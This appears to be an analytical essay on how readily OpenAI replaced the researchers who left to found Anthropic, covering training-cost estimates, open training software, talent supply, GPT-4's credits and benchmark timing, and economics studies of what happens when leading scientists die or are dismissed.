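Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and P is the list price of an operation. K is the project's total computation divided by that of the final run, so it is high if a team needs many experiments and restarts. U is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the team achieves. D is the share of the list price that it pays, which is lowest for a company that owns its computers. At 2022 prices, GPT-3's final run would have cost about $816,000 if K, D and U were all 1. Cottier's examples then give these bills:

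| Team | K | U | D | Computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top lab that has trained a very similar model | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four engineers who each have a year's experience of billion-parameter models | 4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

He rounds these up to budgets of about $2 million for a top lab and $10 million for the least experienced team, and is 70% confident that they are right to within a factor of two.

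Much of the difference comes from owning computers. If the least experienced team had the top lab's discount, its bill would fall from $8.6 million to $4.1 million. The remaining factor of about four comes from inexperience. OpenAI could easily have paid an extra $3 million to repeat GPT-3 with less experienced people. But it wanted larger models, and the extra cost grows with the size of the run, reaching $31 million for a model that takes ten times as much computation.

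The formula doesn't include time. A team that runs more experiments and uses its chips less efficiently also finishes later, unless it can get more chips. The examples are also hypothetical, since no group of four had trained a GPT-3-like model. Apart from BLOOM, whose core team is hard to count, every successful project came from a lab with a team of ten or more.

### EleutherAI

The closest thing to a test of what a small team could do is EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers who set out to copy GPT-3. They got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, announced in February 2022. Training it took about 9.3 × 10²² operations, 30% of GPT-3's total, and it performed worse than GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for free because it wanted to test its new hardware.

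Cottier attributes the smaller size of EleutherAI's model to a lack of computing power, since CoreWeave had a limited budget and chips were scarce. But EleutherAI may have stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice, which would make the model's size weaker evidence for his ranking.

EleutherAI's work is more informative about skill. Sid Black and Stella Biderman did most of it, and their program ran the chips at about 38% of maximum speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Black thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team could have built a GPT-3-like model with enough computers. Cottier called this overconfident in one part of his study, but elsewhere gave a 65% chance to much the same claim.

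Biderman put the team's success down to practice. It had already trained several models with one to four billion parameters and another with six billion. It had also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and she said it "probably got a bit lucky". Like Collins's laser builders, the team learned from more than published papers, but its members got the know-how by talking to other labs, without having worked on GPT-3.

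### Free software

Nvidia's free program is called Megatron-LM, and Microsoft's is called DeepSpeed. Nvidia first released Megatron-LM in September 2019. It can split the large tables of numbers in each layer of a model among several chips, which each do part of every multiplication. It can also put different layers on different chips, with each chip passing its results to the next. A team can run many copies of this whole arrangement on different text and average the changes that each copy computes. In April 2021 Deepak Narayanan and colleagues explained how to combine all three methods on thousands of chips.

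When many chips train copies of the same model, each chip normally stores its own set of records about every parameter. Microsoft's DeepSpeed can save memory by dividing one set among all the chips. GPT-3's set takes up 2.8 trillion bytes, or 2.8 billion bytes per chip when divided among 1,000 chips, but the chips then have to send one another more data.

Jurassic-1-Jumbo, OPT, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model were all built with Megatron-LM. A graduate student who had copied GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with Megatron-LM and enough money "a high school student could do it". That was an exaggeration even for GPT-2. Black found both programs frustrating to use and extend, though he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

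Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much time groups lost when they had to write such code themselves. Cottier's best guess is that gaps in the available software delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more money and better-qualified people. He also thinks EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published settings instead of searching for its own. If these guesses are roughly right, having OpenAI's private code would have saved a strong team a few weeks. OpenAI kept that code after the founders left, so its new people would have lost even less time writing their own.

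Even with software, a team has to work out for itself why a run has gone wrong. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that the first attempt at a large model probably won't work, so a team needs people who can understand what is happening and fix it. The researcher said this took less creativity than most people believe. Teams using the programs therefore needed fewer specialists, but still needed some.

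### How fast newcomers learned

A good programmer could learn enough machine learning to be useful in less than a year. Six months of study was enough for Tom Brown to get into OpenAI, though he didn't start in machine learning there. In *How I made the switch to AI research*, he describes working through courses with other members of a shared workspace for people changing careers. He told Y Combinator, in an interview transcribed by InfoCaptor, that he had a B-minus in linear algebra, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman encouraged him because few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems (programs that run on many machines at once).

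Brown took much longer to be ready to lead, since between four and five years passed from his first course to GPT-3. Someone who joined in 2021 could probably have learned faster, because they could be shown methods that Brown's team had to invent. Brown was also lucky to join OpenAI when it needed engineers for many jobs besides machine learning. He was one of its first 20 or so employees, according to IANS's *Friends’ AI warning changed Brown’s career* (2026).

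In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, Brockman recalls that he gave up after his first attempt to learn machine learning in 2017, when small bugs kept corrupting his results. He tried again in late 2018 and felt ready for a real project after three months of study. He said OpenAI's training programmes had shown that software engineers who know linear algebra and probability can become machine learning engineers after a few months of study, though he was also advertising jobs at OpenAI. He had better help than most, since Ilya Sutskever advised his project. He wrote that he still needed more experience in setting up a network and choosing how large its adjustments should be during training, both of which matter a great deal in a large run.

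Some people needed even less preparation. Daniel Ziegler left a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer*). But he already had experience in machine learning, and labs could readily hire doctoral students like him.

These are all success stories, and people who tried and failed seldom get interviews. In OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), two employees describe the company's programmes for people from other fields. Christina Kim, a software engineer, joined through the six-month Scholars Program in a group of about nine and went on to work on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Brydon Eastman, a mathematician who had modelled cancer growth, came through a later programme, the Residency, and remembers that only about half of his group received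 job offers. He thought the others had often spent too long perfecting an idea before getting any results. At that rate, a group of nine would produce four or five researchers, so the programmes could not have expanded the field quickly unless they had been much larger.

Many people wanted to try. In late 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had 500 applicants for a machine learning course with 30 places. Redwood wrote in its rejection letter, quoted in a comment on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, that many of those it turned away seemed "very promising and competent". Yet the post itself was an appeal from Anthropic, which could not find enough great engineers. Anthropic wanted people who could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library, or learn to do so in a month or two, and most applicants for a beginners' course probably could not do that.

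The number of people with doctorates in machine learning understates the supply. Jones, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the appeal, surveyed the company's technical staff when it had 24 members. Twelve had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had one in machine learning, though Anthropic hired two people who did soon afterwards. Jones warned that Anthropic was unusual, and several of the 24 had learned the field at OpenAI. Still, physicists and programmers could do this work, and there are far more of them than machine learning graduates.

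Very few people learned to train large models without any higher education. Chris Olah worked at leading labs without a degree, but he says in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad* that almost everyone who asks him for advice should go to university, because learning alone takes so much self-discipline.

The shortage of people who could train a large model probably came more from the small number of large training runs than from a lack of people willing to learn. A programmer can learn the basics on one chip, but has to work with thousands of chips to learn how to find a fault among them. In 2021 perhaps ten organisations could offer that experience, and each had room for only a few beginners at a time.

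### What the labs paid

AI researchers were already highly paid in 2016. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had to publish its highest salaries, and The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* reports that Sutskever received more than $1.9 million that year. Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March, received over $800,000, and Pieter Abbeel, who joined in June, received $425,000. These sums include signing bonuses. OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on salaries and benefits in its first year, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, so these three received roughly 45% of it.

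Ordinary specialists earned much less but were still well paid. DeepMind's staff cost an average of $345,000 each in 2016, according to Gulf News' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*. HR Dive reports that specialists, including new PhD graduates, earned $300,000 to $500,000 in pay and shares in 2017. It also cites Element AI's estimate that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI projects. Only about 100 people could have trained a GPT-3-like model in early 2021, so general AI skills were far more common than the founders' speciality.

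OpenAI paid its best people less than they could have earned elsewhere. According to Teslarati, Sutskever said that he and others had turned down offers several times as large. An employer that researchers want to work for can hire them for less, so OpenAI probably found it easier to fill the founders' posts than its salaries would suggest. By 2021, though, it had to compete with Anthropic for people who cared about OpenAI's original mission.

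In June 2025, Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than 50 times Sutskever's 2016 pay. Altman had reason to exaggerate a rival's spending, but even a tenth of that amount would have been far more than OpenAI paid anyone in 2016.

### Scarce people or rich employers

Pay can be high because few people can do a job, or because employers have a lot of money and want to hire many more people who can. If employers want x% more people than before at any given salary, pay rises by x/(s + d)% and employment rises by s times that percentage, where s and d are again the elasticities of supply and demand.

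With d = 1, a 5% rise in pay could come from a 7.5% rise in demand when people are scarce (s = 0.5), or from a 20% rise when they are not (s = 3). Employment would rise by 2.5% in the first case and 15% in the second, so judging scarcity from pay also requires knowing how many people were hired.

A company can grow by hiring people from others, so DeepMind's growth from about 50 people when Google bought it in 2014 to 400 in 2016 doesn't prove that researchers were plentiful. Sutskever and Goodfellow both came to OpenAI from Google, and Abbeel was on leave from a professorship at Berkeley. All three already worked in AI research, so hiring them added to the field only if filling their old jobs eventually brought in someone new.

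Pay in 2025 is an even worse guide to how many people could train a large model in 2021, because a skilled person is worth more to an employer that spends more on computing. Someone who makes a training run 5% cheaper saves $600,000 on a $12 million run like GPT-3's, and $50 million on a $1 billion run. The second employer can afford to pay that person far more, even if the skill has become more common. Many more people learned to train large models between 2021 and 2025, but companies' budgets grew so much that pay rose anyway. The offers of 2025 therefore don't show that hardly anyone could have replaced the founders in 2021.

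### Short-run and long-run supply

No one has measured the elasticity of supply for people who can train large models, so any estimate is a judgement. A reasonable range for the field as a whole is 0.2 to 1 over the first year and 1.5 to 4 over three to five years.

The first-year range starts above zero because people with related experience, such as Ziegler or the engineers who had trained smaller models, could move into the work within months. It stops at 1 because higher pay could do little to shorten the time that someone with only ordinary programming experience needed to learn the work. That person needed at least several months of study and then practice on a large cluster, which few employers had.

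The growth in the number of teams gives some support to the long-run range. One organisation had built a GPT-3-like model by May 2020, and 11 had done so by September 2022. With 11 to 25 people per team, the number of people with this experience rose from about 25 to between 120 and 275. If pay doubled over the same period, which is only an assumption, the elasticity would be between 2.3 and 3.5. That is probably too high, because better software and GPT-3's fame would have drawn people in even at the old salaries. But many people need more than two years to change careers, which would make the estimate too low, so the range extends both below and above these figures.

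| Period | Supply elasticity s | Share of a departure that newcomers offset if d = 1 | Share if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.2–1 | 17–50% | 29–67% |
| Three to five years | 1.5–4 | 60–80% | 75–89% |

These figures are for someone who leaves the field altogether, and OpenAI's own posts were easier to fill. They also average over different jobs. The upper end of each range is more realistic for an engineer who joined an existing team, and the lower end for someone who had to lead the training of a new model, because even Brown took more than four years to get that far.

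## How OpenAI filled the gap

OpenAI filled most of the founders' jobs with existing employees. Few people could train a large model in early 2021, so this was the quickest option. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. It also recruited from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere, though several of those people arrived too late to help with GPT-4's pre-training. Alignment research at OpenAI recovered well, but interpretability research mostly stopped.

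### Who took over each job

When Dario Amodei left, OpenAI made Mira Murati senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships. Altman called safety a key part of her new job. She had helped lead the launch of the API, through which customers pay to use OpenAI's models. According to the Observer, she had joined in 2018 as vice-president of applied AI and partnerships, after working as a product manager at Tesla. *OpenAI leadership team update* (Altman, 2022) announced her promotion to chief technology officer.

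Murati took Amodei's place in management but did not replace him as a scientist. Ilya Sutskever, who had set the research direction with Amodei, remained chief scientist. Bob McGrew, a full-time employee since 2017, later held Amodei's old title of vice-president of research, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him about GPT-4.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits people by task, much as the GPT-3 paper did, so readers can compare who led similar work on the two models.

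| Work | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lead | Dario Amodei | Jakub Pachocki (pre-training) |
| Engineering | Tom Brown | Greg Brockman (infrastructure), Christopher Berner (supercomputing), Trevor Cai (training speed) |
| Training data | Ben Mann, Alec Radford | Nick Ryder, Qiming Yuan, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Forecasting the gains from scale | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish | Mo Bavarian, Benjamin Sokolowsky |
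| Analysis of risks and effects on society | Jack Clark | Sandhini Agarwal, Gretchen Krueger |

The match is loose because bigger projects divide work differently. GPT-4 also needed a large team for reinforcement learning, which GPT-3 did not use. John Schulman led that team, Barret Zoph led its training work, and Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe led its alignment work.

Pachocki is the clearest case of someone already at OpenAI who could take on the founders' work. He had been there since 2017 and led research on a program that played the video game Dota 2. The GPT-3 paper thanks him only for suggesting test tasks. After GPT-4, Altman said "we wouldn't be here without him", according to Analytics India Magazine. Chief executives naturally praise colleagues at launches, but Pachocki's credits on GPT-4 as overall lead and head of optimisation support the praise.

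Brockman may have contributed more because Amodei, who had said he couldn't work with Brockman, had left. By May 2022 Brockman was president and, in Altman's words, "currently focused on training our flagship AI systems". If their quarrel had kept him away from such work, the departures allowed him to do it, though OpenAI also lost several experts.

### Existing staff and later hires

The GPT-4 credits don't include joining dates, but earlier papers give dates by which many of the contributors had joined OpenAI. The table uses these dates to sort the 18 core contributors to pre-training.

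| Earliest evidence | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| At OpenAI by 2020 | 12 | Berner, Brockman, David Farhi, Chris Hesse, Pachocki, Alex Paino, Michael Petrov, Ryder, Szymon Sidor, Nikolas Tezak, Yuan, Zaremba |
| At OpenAI by July 2021 | 3 | Shantanu Jain, Mikhail Pavlov, Phil Tillet |
| Later hire from DeepMind | 1 | Cai |
| Unclear | 2 | Kyle Kosic, Amin Tootoonchian |

At least two-thirds of the group were at OpenAI before the founders left. Only Berner, Hesse and Ryder co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Most of the others came from two older projects, the Dota 2 program and a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube.

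According to a TubeGraph summary, McGrew later said that OpenAI stopped its robotics and games work to concentrate on language models, and that this was painful but critical. OpenAI has said it made the robotics decision in October 2020, two months before it announced Amodei's departure. When the founders left, OpenAI therefore already had experienced engineers changing projects, some of whom were used to very large training runs.

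This made the posts easier to fill. But without the split, people like Pachocki and Tezak would probably have worked on language models in other posts alongside the founders, and OpenAI lost whatever they would have done there.

Much of the GPT-3 team was still at OpenAI too. Eighteen of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors are listed as contributors to GPT-4, including all six who had tuned OpenAI's computer clusters. Eight had gone to Anthropic. Of the other five, Melanie Subbiah tested GPT-4 as an outside expert, and the remaining four are not in GPT-4's credits.

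OpenAI relied more on recruits for reinforcement learning and alignment. At least six of the 23 core contributors in those areas had joined the company by 2020: Brockman, Lowe, Long Ouyang, Schulman, Jerry Tworek and Zaremba. Zoph and Liam Fedus came from Google. Across the whole GPT-4 project, at least eight contributors had recently co-written papers on language models at Google or DeepMind. Two of them, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, co-wrote a Google paper from October 2022, after OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4.

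By recruiting these people, OpenAI passed some of its shortage on to its main rivals. But it also hired Ben Wang and Leo Gao, who had built models with the volunteers of EleutherAI. Wang had created a six-billion-parameter model with one other person, and he later led part of the work that let GPT-4 handle longer texts. People like him had barely entered the field when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

OpenAI also used far more people for GPT-4 than for GPT-3. Hou (2023), in *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4*, counted 284 names in GPT-4's credits, although these include lawyers and press officers. A fairer comparison is between the four people credited with GPT-3's pre-training experiments and the 24 credited with watching over GPT-4's training run. A bigger run needs more people whoever leads it, so the increase doesn't mean that each founder was worth several successors. But GPT-4 is only evidence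 about what a much larger team could do, so it doesn't show whether the founders could be replaced one for one.

### From Codex to GPT-4

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | Wrote computer programs |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Followed instructions, after training on human feedback |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 | A stronger successor to GPT-3 (the date is the end of training) |
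| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A free chatbot based on GPT-3.5 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A much more capable model that could also interpret images |

The first two models, Codex and InstructGPT, are poor tests of the replacements because members of the founding group had contributed to both. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph co-authored the Codex paper, which OpenAI published about seven months after the split. Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano co-authored the InstructGPT paper. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reported InstructGPT's release as an advance in alignment, but the model built on the method that Christiano had developed with Amodei and Brown.

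ChatGPT's enormous public impact is little evidence of how replaceable Anthropic's founders were. McGrew recalled that the team would have counted 1,000 users as a success, according to TubeGraph. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months earlier, and deciding to offer it as a free chatbot required different talents from those the founders had taken with them.

GPT-4 is better evidence. It did very well on a simulated bar exam and got top marks in many Advanced Placement exams, but Fortune (2023) noted its poor scores in English literature and composition. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. So the successors of Kaplan and McCandlish had mastered one of the founders' most distinctive skills, though they had the published scaling laws to start from.

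### Was there a delay?

OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in June 2018, according to Contrary Research. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The intervals were 8, 15 and 34 months, so the last was more than twice as long as the one before. The founders were still at OpenAI for the first seven months of that last interval.

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, 27 months after it published GPT-3, and then spent more than six months testing and fine-tuning the model before releasing it. Even without that final stage, the gap was much longer than the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

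A new generation also often needs about 100 times as much computation as the last, according to TubeGraph's summary of McGrew's remarks. OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4 used, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 65 times as much as GPT-3. By these estimates, computation grew about 40-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and only about fourfold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

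Growth that fast could hardly have continued, whoever ran the project. GPT-2 was cheap enough that OpenAI could multiply its cost by 100 and still use a computer Microsoft was already building. Multiplying the $12 million cost of GPT-3's final run by 65 would give $780 million, although better chips and software kept the actual cost far below that.

OpenAI's old supercomputer was also too slow. It had 10,000 V100 chips, each capable of at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and GPT-3's training ran at 21% of the maximum. At that rate GPT-4 would have taken

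2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.21) ≈ 7.6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 2.4 years. Even at the 47% that Meta later reached with newer chips, it would have taken 13 months. OpenAI therefore needed a new machine, and McGrew described building data centres as slow work that takes several years.

OpenAI says it spent the two years before GPT-4's release rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft, and that it trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the new system. Brown and Mann had helped write the old software, and the rebuilding began soon after they left. They could probably have sped it up, but finishing the software sooner would not have brought GPT-4 forward by much if the supercomputer wasn't ready.

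Google and DeepMind are a rough comparison, since they lost none of the thirteen. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects where random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Developer | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Announced May 2020 | 44% |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Trained by early 2022 | 70% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Announced March 2022 | 68% |
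| PaLM | Google | Announced April 2022 | 69% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Pre-trained by August 2022 | 86% |

DeepMind had overtaken GPT-3 by the time Amodei left, so his departure can't explain why OpenAI lost its lead. OpenAI caught up by about early 2022 and was well ahead by the end of that summer. The first date is approximate because OpenAI measured GPT-3.5's score on a later, fine-tuned version. Google first claimed to have beaten GPT-4 on most tests in December 2023, when it announced Gemini.

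OpenAI overtook Google after the departures, which suggests that they did not cripple it. But Google is an imperfect comparison because its leaders had refused to pool their computers for one giant model, and it was slow to release what it had. OpenAI could have lost several months to the departures and still overtaken Google.

These facts fit anything from no delay to a delay of about six months. A delay of more than a year is hard to believe, because it would mean that OpenAI could have finished pre-training GPT-4 before August 2021 if the founders had stayed. That is eight months before Google announced PaLM, which used about an eighth as much computation as GPT-4.

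### Microsoft, earlier research and products

Microsoft's support makes it hard to credit OpenAI's progress to its staff alone. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* thanks Microsoft's cloud division for helping to design and manage the computers used to train the model. Microsoft invested again in January 2023, too late for GPT-4's pre-training, but the successors already had more computing power than almost anyone else in the field.

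Anthropic's progress gives some idea of how much OpenAI's computing power mattered, because Anthropic had the founders' experience without it. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, a year after GPT-4, was Anthropic's first model to beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published. Money and computing power seem to have mattered more over those three years than having the people who led GPT-3. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of computing power, because Anthropic also released models more cautiously and had to build a company from nothing.

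The researchers who took over at OpenAI also inherited GPT-3, its training code and several years of work on learning from human feedback, some of it by the people who had just left. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper then gave every laboratory a better estimate of how much text to train a model on. The departures could do little damage to finished work. Any loss of new ideas would show up later and be much harder to trace.

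The effect of OpenAI's turn towards products is less clear. Products brought in revenue and customer feedback but also took up staff. The GPT-4 credits list 19 core contributors to deployment, one more than for pre-training. Amodei, who wanted less emphasis on products, might have assigned some of those people differently. Part of any slowdown in research could therefore have come from OpenAI's choice to focus on products, rather than from difficulty replacing him.

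### What GPT-4 can't tell us about the founders

Suppose OpenAI would have finished pre-training GPT-4 in March 2022 if Anthropic's founders had stayed, five months before it actually did in August. The public would still have seen a company lose some famous researchers and then release the best model in the world. They would have seen the same thing if keeping the founders would have made no difference or slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI's success shows that it didn't collapse after they left, but we can't tell from that success which of these cases is true.

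Looking for work that went badly after the founders left might narrow the range, but there is little sign of this in GPT-4's pre-training. OpenAI forecast the loss accurately, kept a very large run going and produced an excellent model. However, companies rarely publish their failed runs, and there is no record of the ideas that departed colleagues would have had if they had stayed.

If Anthropic's founders had still been running research at OpenAI, they might have improved its models but delayed their release. They held back an early version of Claude, and they might also have argued against releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, ChatGPT came out early because they had left, and its release doesn't show that anyone had matched their technical skill.

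### Alignment research

In 2021 OpenAI hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to replace Paul Christiano as leader of its main alignment team. According to *Jan Leike*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS, he had built early versions of learning from human feedback at DeepMind. He had also worked with Christiano, Brown and Amodei on their 2017 paper about it.

Leike was about as close a substitute as OpenAI could have found, and it hired him within months. But his move left a vacancy at DeepMind, so the field as a whole gained only if DeepMind then found someone new or Leike got more done at OpenAI than he would have at DeepMind.

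Most of the alignment team stayed, and by 2022 the company had added many more people. One employee estimated that year that about 30 of its researchers worked on alignment, 15 on policy and 100 on capabilities. The alignment team had seven members in 2020. The 30 included people outside that team, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the number of people working on alignment had clearly grown.

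Their output was substantial. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu, describes models that summarised books, looked up facts on the web and criticised their own answers. People shown such criticisms found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries. People also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger that had not learned from human feedback. Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

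The team then made GPT-4 safer to use. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, and it produced toxic text in 0.73% of one set of tests, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. In one new technique, OpenAI gave GPT-4 written rules for classifying answers, for example as a proper refusal or a harmful reply, and used those classifications to reward the model during training. OpenAI admitted that users could still get around these protections.

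GPT-4 also did much better than an Anthropic model on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is weak evidence that the successors outdid the founders, because the Anthropic model was a year older and had only 52 billion parameters. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it used well over 100 times as much computation as Anthropic did.

How much of this counts as safety research is debatable. Training on human feedback made OpenAI's models less harmful, but it also made them far more useful to paying customers, which gave the company a commercial reason to replace the people who did it. Leike and his co-authors did not expect the method to be enough for AI much more capable than people. They wanted to use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, which was closer to the long-term research Christiano had pursued.

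### Interpretability research

Nobody replaced Chris Olah at OpenAI. Several members of his team stayed after the split, but most interpretability research there stopped. A few papers they had written with him came out in early 2021, and then most of the team moved to other work.

OpenAI still had people who knew how to do interpretability research, but it gave them different jobs. Gabriel Goh, Chelsea Voss and Michael Petrov had all published interpretability papers with Olah. According to the GPT-4 credits, Goh helped lead the work on longer texts, Voss led the running of tests and Petrov led the checks for faulty hardware.

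In August 2022 Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in interpretability, and invited researchers to apply. By then the interpretability role had effectively been empty for more than a year and a half. People who wanted to do this work could join Olah at Anthropic, and OpenAI had less to offer them.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2023, when it published a study in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to. Goh and Nick Cammarata, another of Olah's former colleagues, were among the authors. For about two years before that, OpenAI had contributed very little to the research Olah had led there. He and his new colleagues had continued it at Anthropic, so the field lost much less than OpenAI did.

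## What other departures of leading researchers show

We can't tell from OpenAI's record after 2021 how it would have done if Anthropic's founders had stayed. Other laboratories have lost leading researchers, but people often leave because their employer is already in trouble, so their leaving may not have caused the trouble that followed. Economists avoid this problem by studying people who were lost for reasons unrelated to how the work was going, usually sudden death. In most of these studies, the work of close collaborators suffered for years, while the employer or the field recovered.

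### Scientists who died suddenly

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their co-authors and compared them with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output (papers weighted by journal standing) fell by about 8% and did not recover. Their output without the dead scientist also fell, by about 5%, so the loss of joint papers does not explain the whole decline.

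Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost 12%, but those at the same institution lost no more than those far away. The loss was larger when the dead scientist had been heavily cited, but not when the scientist had brought in a lot of grant money. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

The average scientist in the study had 47 co-authors, so a loss of 8% among them adds up to about the normal output of 3.8 people (47 × 8%), in addition to the dead scientist's own work. Counting only Dario Amodei's or Tom Brown's own work would leave out this kind of loss at OpenAI. But they had only moved to another company, so the study is a better guide to OpenAI's loss than to the field's.

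### How a field can move on

A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at whole topics. It covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. The researchers used software to find papers on subjects similar to those scientists' work, and compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

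Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. A subfield could still grow because collaborators had written only about 11% of its papers. For every 100 papers, the collaborators' 11 would fall to 8.7 and the other 89 would rise to 96.7, for a total of about 105. This is close to the 5.2% rise that the study measured for all authors together, which is too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The outsiders' contribution kept growing, and after five years it fully made up for the collaborators' decline. However, the counts exclude the dead scientists' own papers, so a subfield that seems to have recovered may still have produced less than it would have with them.

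Most of the newcomers came from other fields, drew on different research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues think the newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on his or her own subject. Fewer entered fields where the remaining collaborators were close-knit or had influence over grants and journals.

Something similar may have happened inside OpenAI, where Greg Brockman and Jakub Pachocki did more work on language models after Amodei left. The comparison is weaker outside OpenAI, because a biologist can enter a new subfield with a grant and a small laboratory, while someone with a better idea for a large language model in 2021 still needed thousands of chips. The study warns against applying its results to sciences where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few big teams.

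### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities. A department that lost 10% of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research (a standard deviation measures how widely output varied), and the loss persisted in the long run. A department that lost 10% of its facilities produced only 0.05 standard deviations less.

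The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, according to a summary of the study on a London School of Economics blog. Dismissals did the most damage when a department lost its best scientists.

These employers did not recover, unlike those in the studies of deaths. But the dismissals drove a large part of a generation of scientists out of the universities at once, so departments had to compete for the few good ones who remained. OpenAI lost thirteen people and could recruit from anywhere. According to the LSE summary, research also depends much more on expensive equipment now, so the finding that people mattered four times as much as buildings may not apply to a laboratory that needs a supercomputer.

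Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science*, which used the same dismissals, found that professors became less productive when they lost good co-authors, but not when their department lost good colleagues. Doctoral students, who had few contacts elsewhere, depended heavily on the quality of the local professors. If OpenAI was similar, the founders' departure hurt its junior researchers more than it hurt experienced colleagues who had worked on other projects. That harm would appear only years later, when those juniors were ready to lead.

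### Inventors and their teams

Companies may replace people more easily than universities do. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then used tax and patent records to compare the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the deceased inventor's co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower.

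Other inventors at the same firm lost nothing and even patented slightly more, perhaps because they inherited the dead inventor's resources or chances of promotion. Co-inventors lost the most if they had worked with the dead inventor for a long time and until recently. They also lost more if the dead inventor had been highly paid, while losing a partner who earned less had no clear effect. Jaravel and colleagues infer that these co-inventors had lost team-specific capital, which grows the longer two inventors work together.

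Judging by this evidence, the founders' departure would have most harmed the few people at OpenAI who had worked with them for years, but several of those people left with them. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt, which is closer to a group leaving together than a researcher's death is. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. Anthropic may have gained in the same way, though its founders chose to leave together, so part of any gain could come from that choice.

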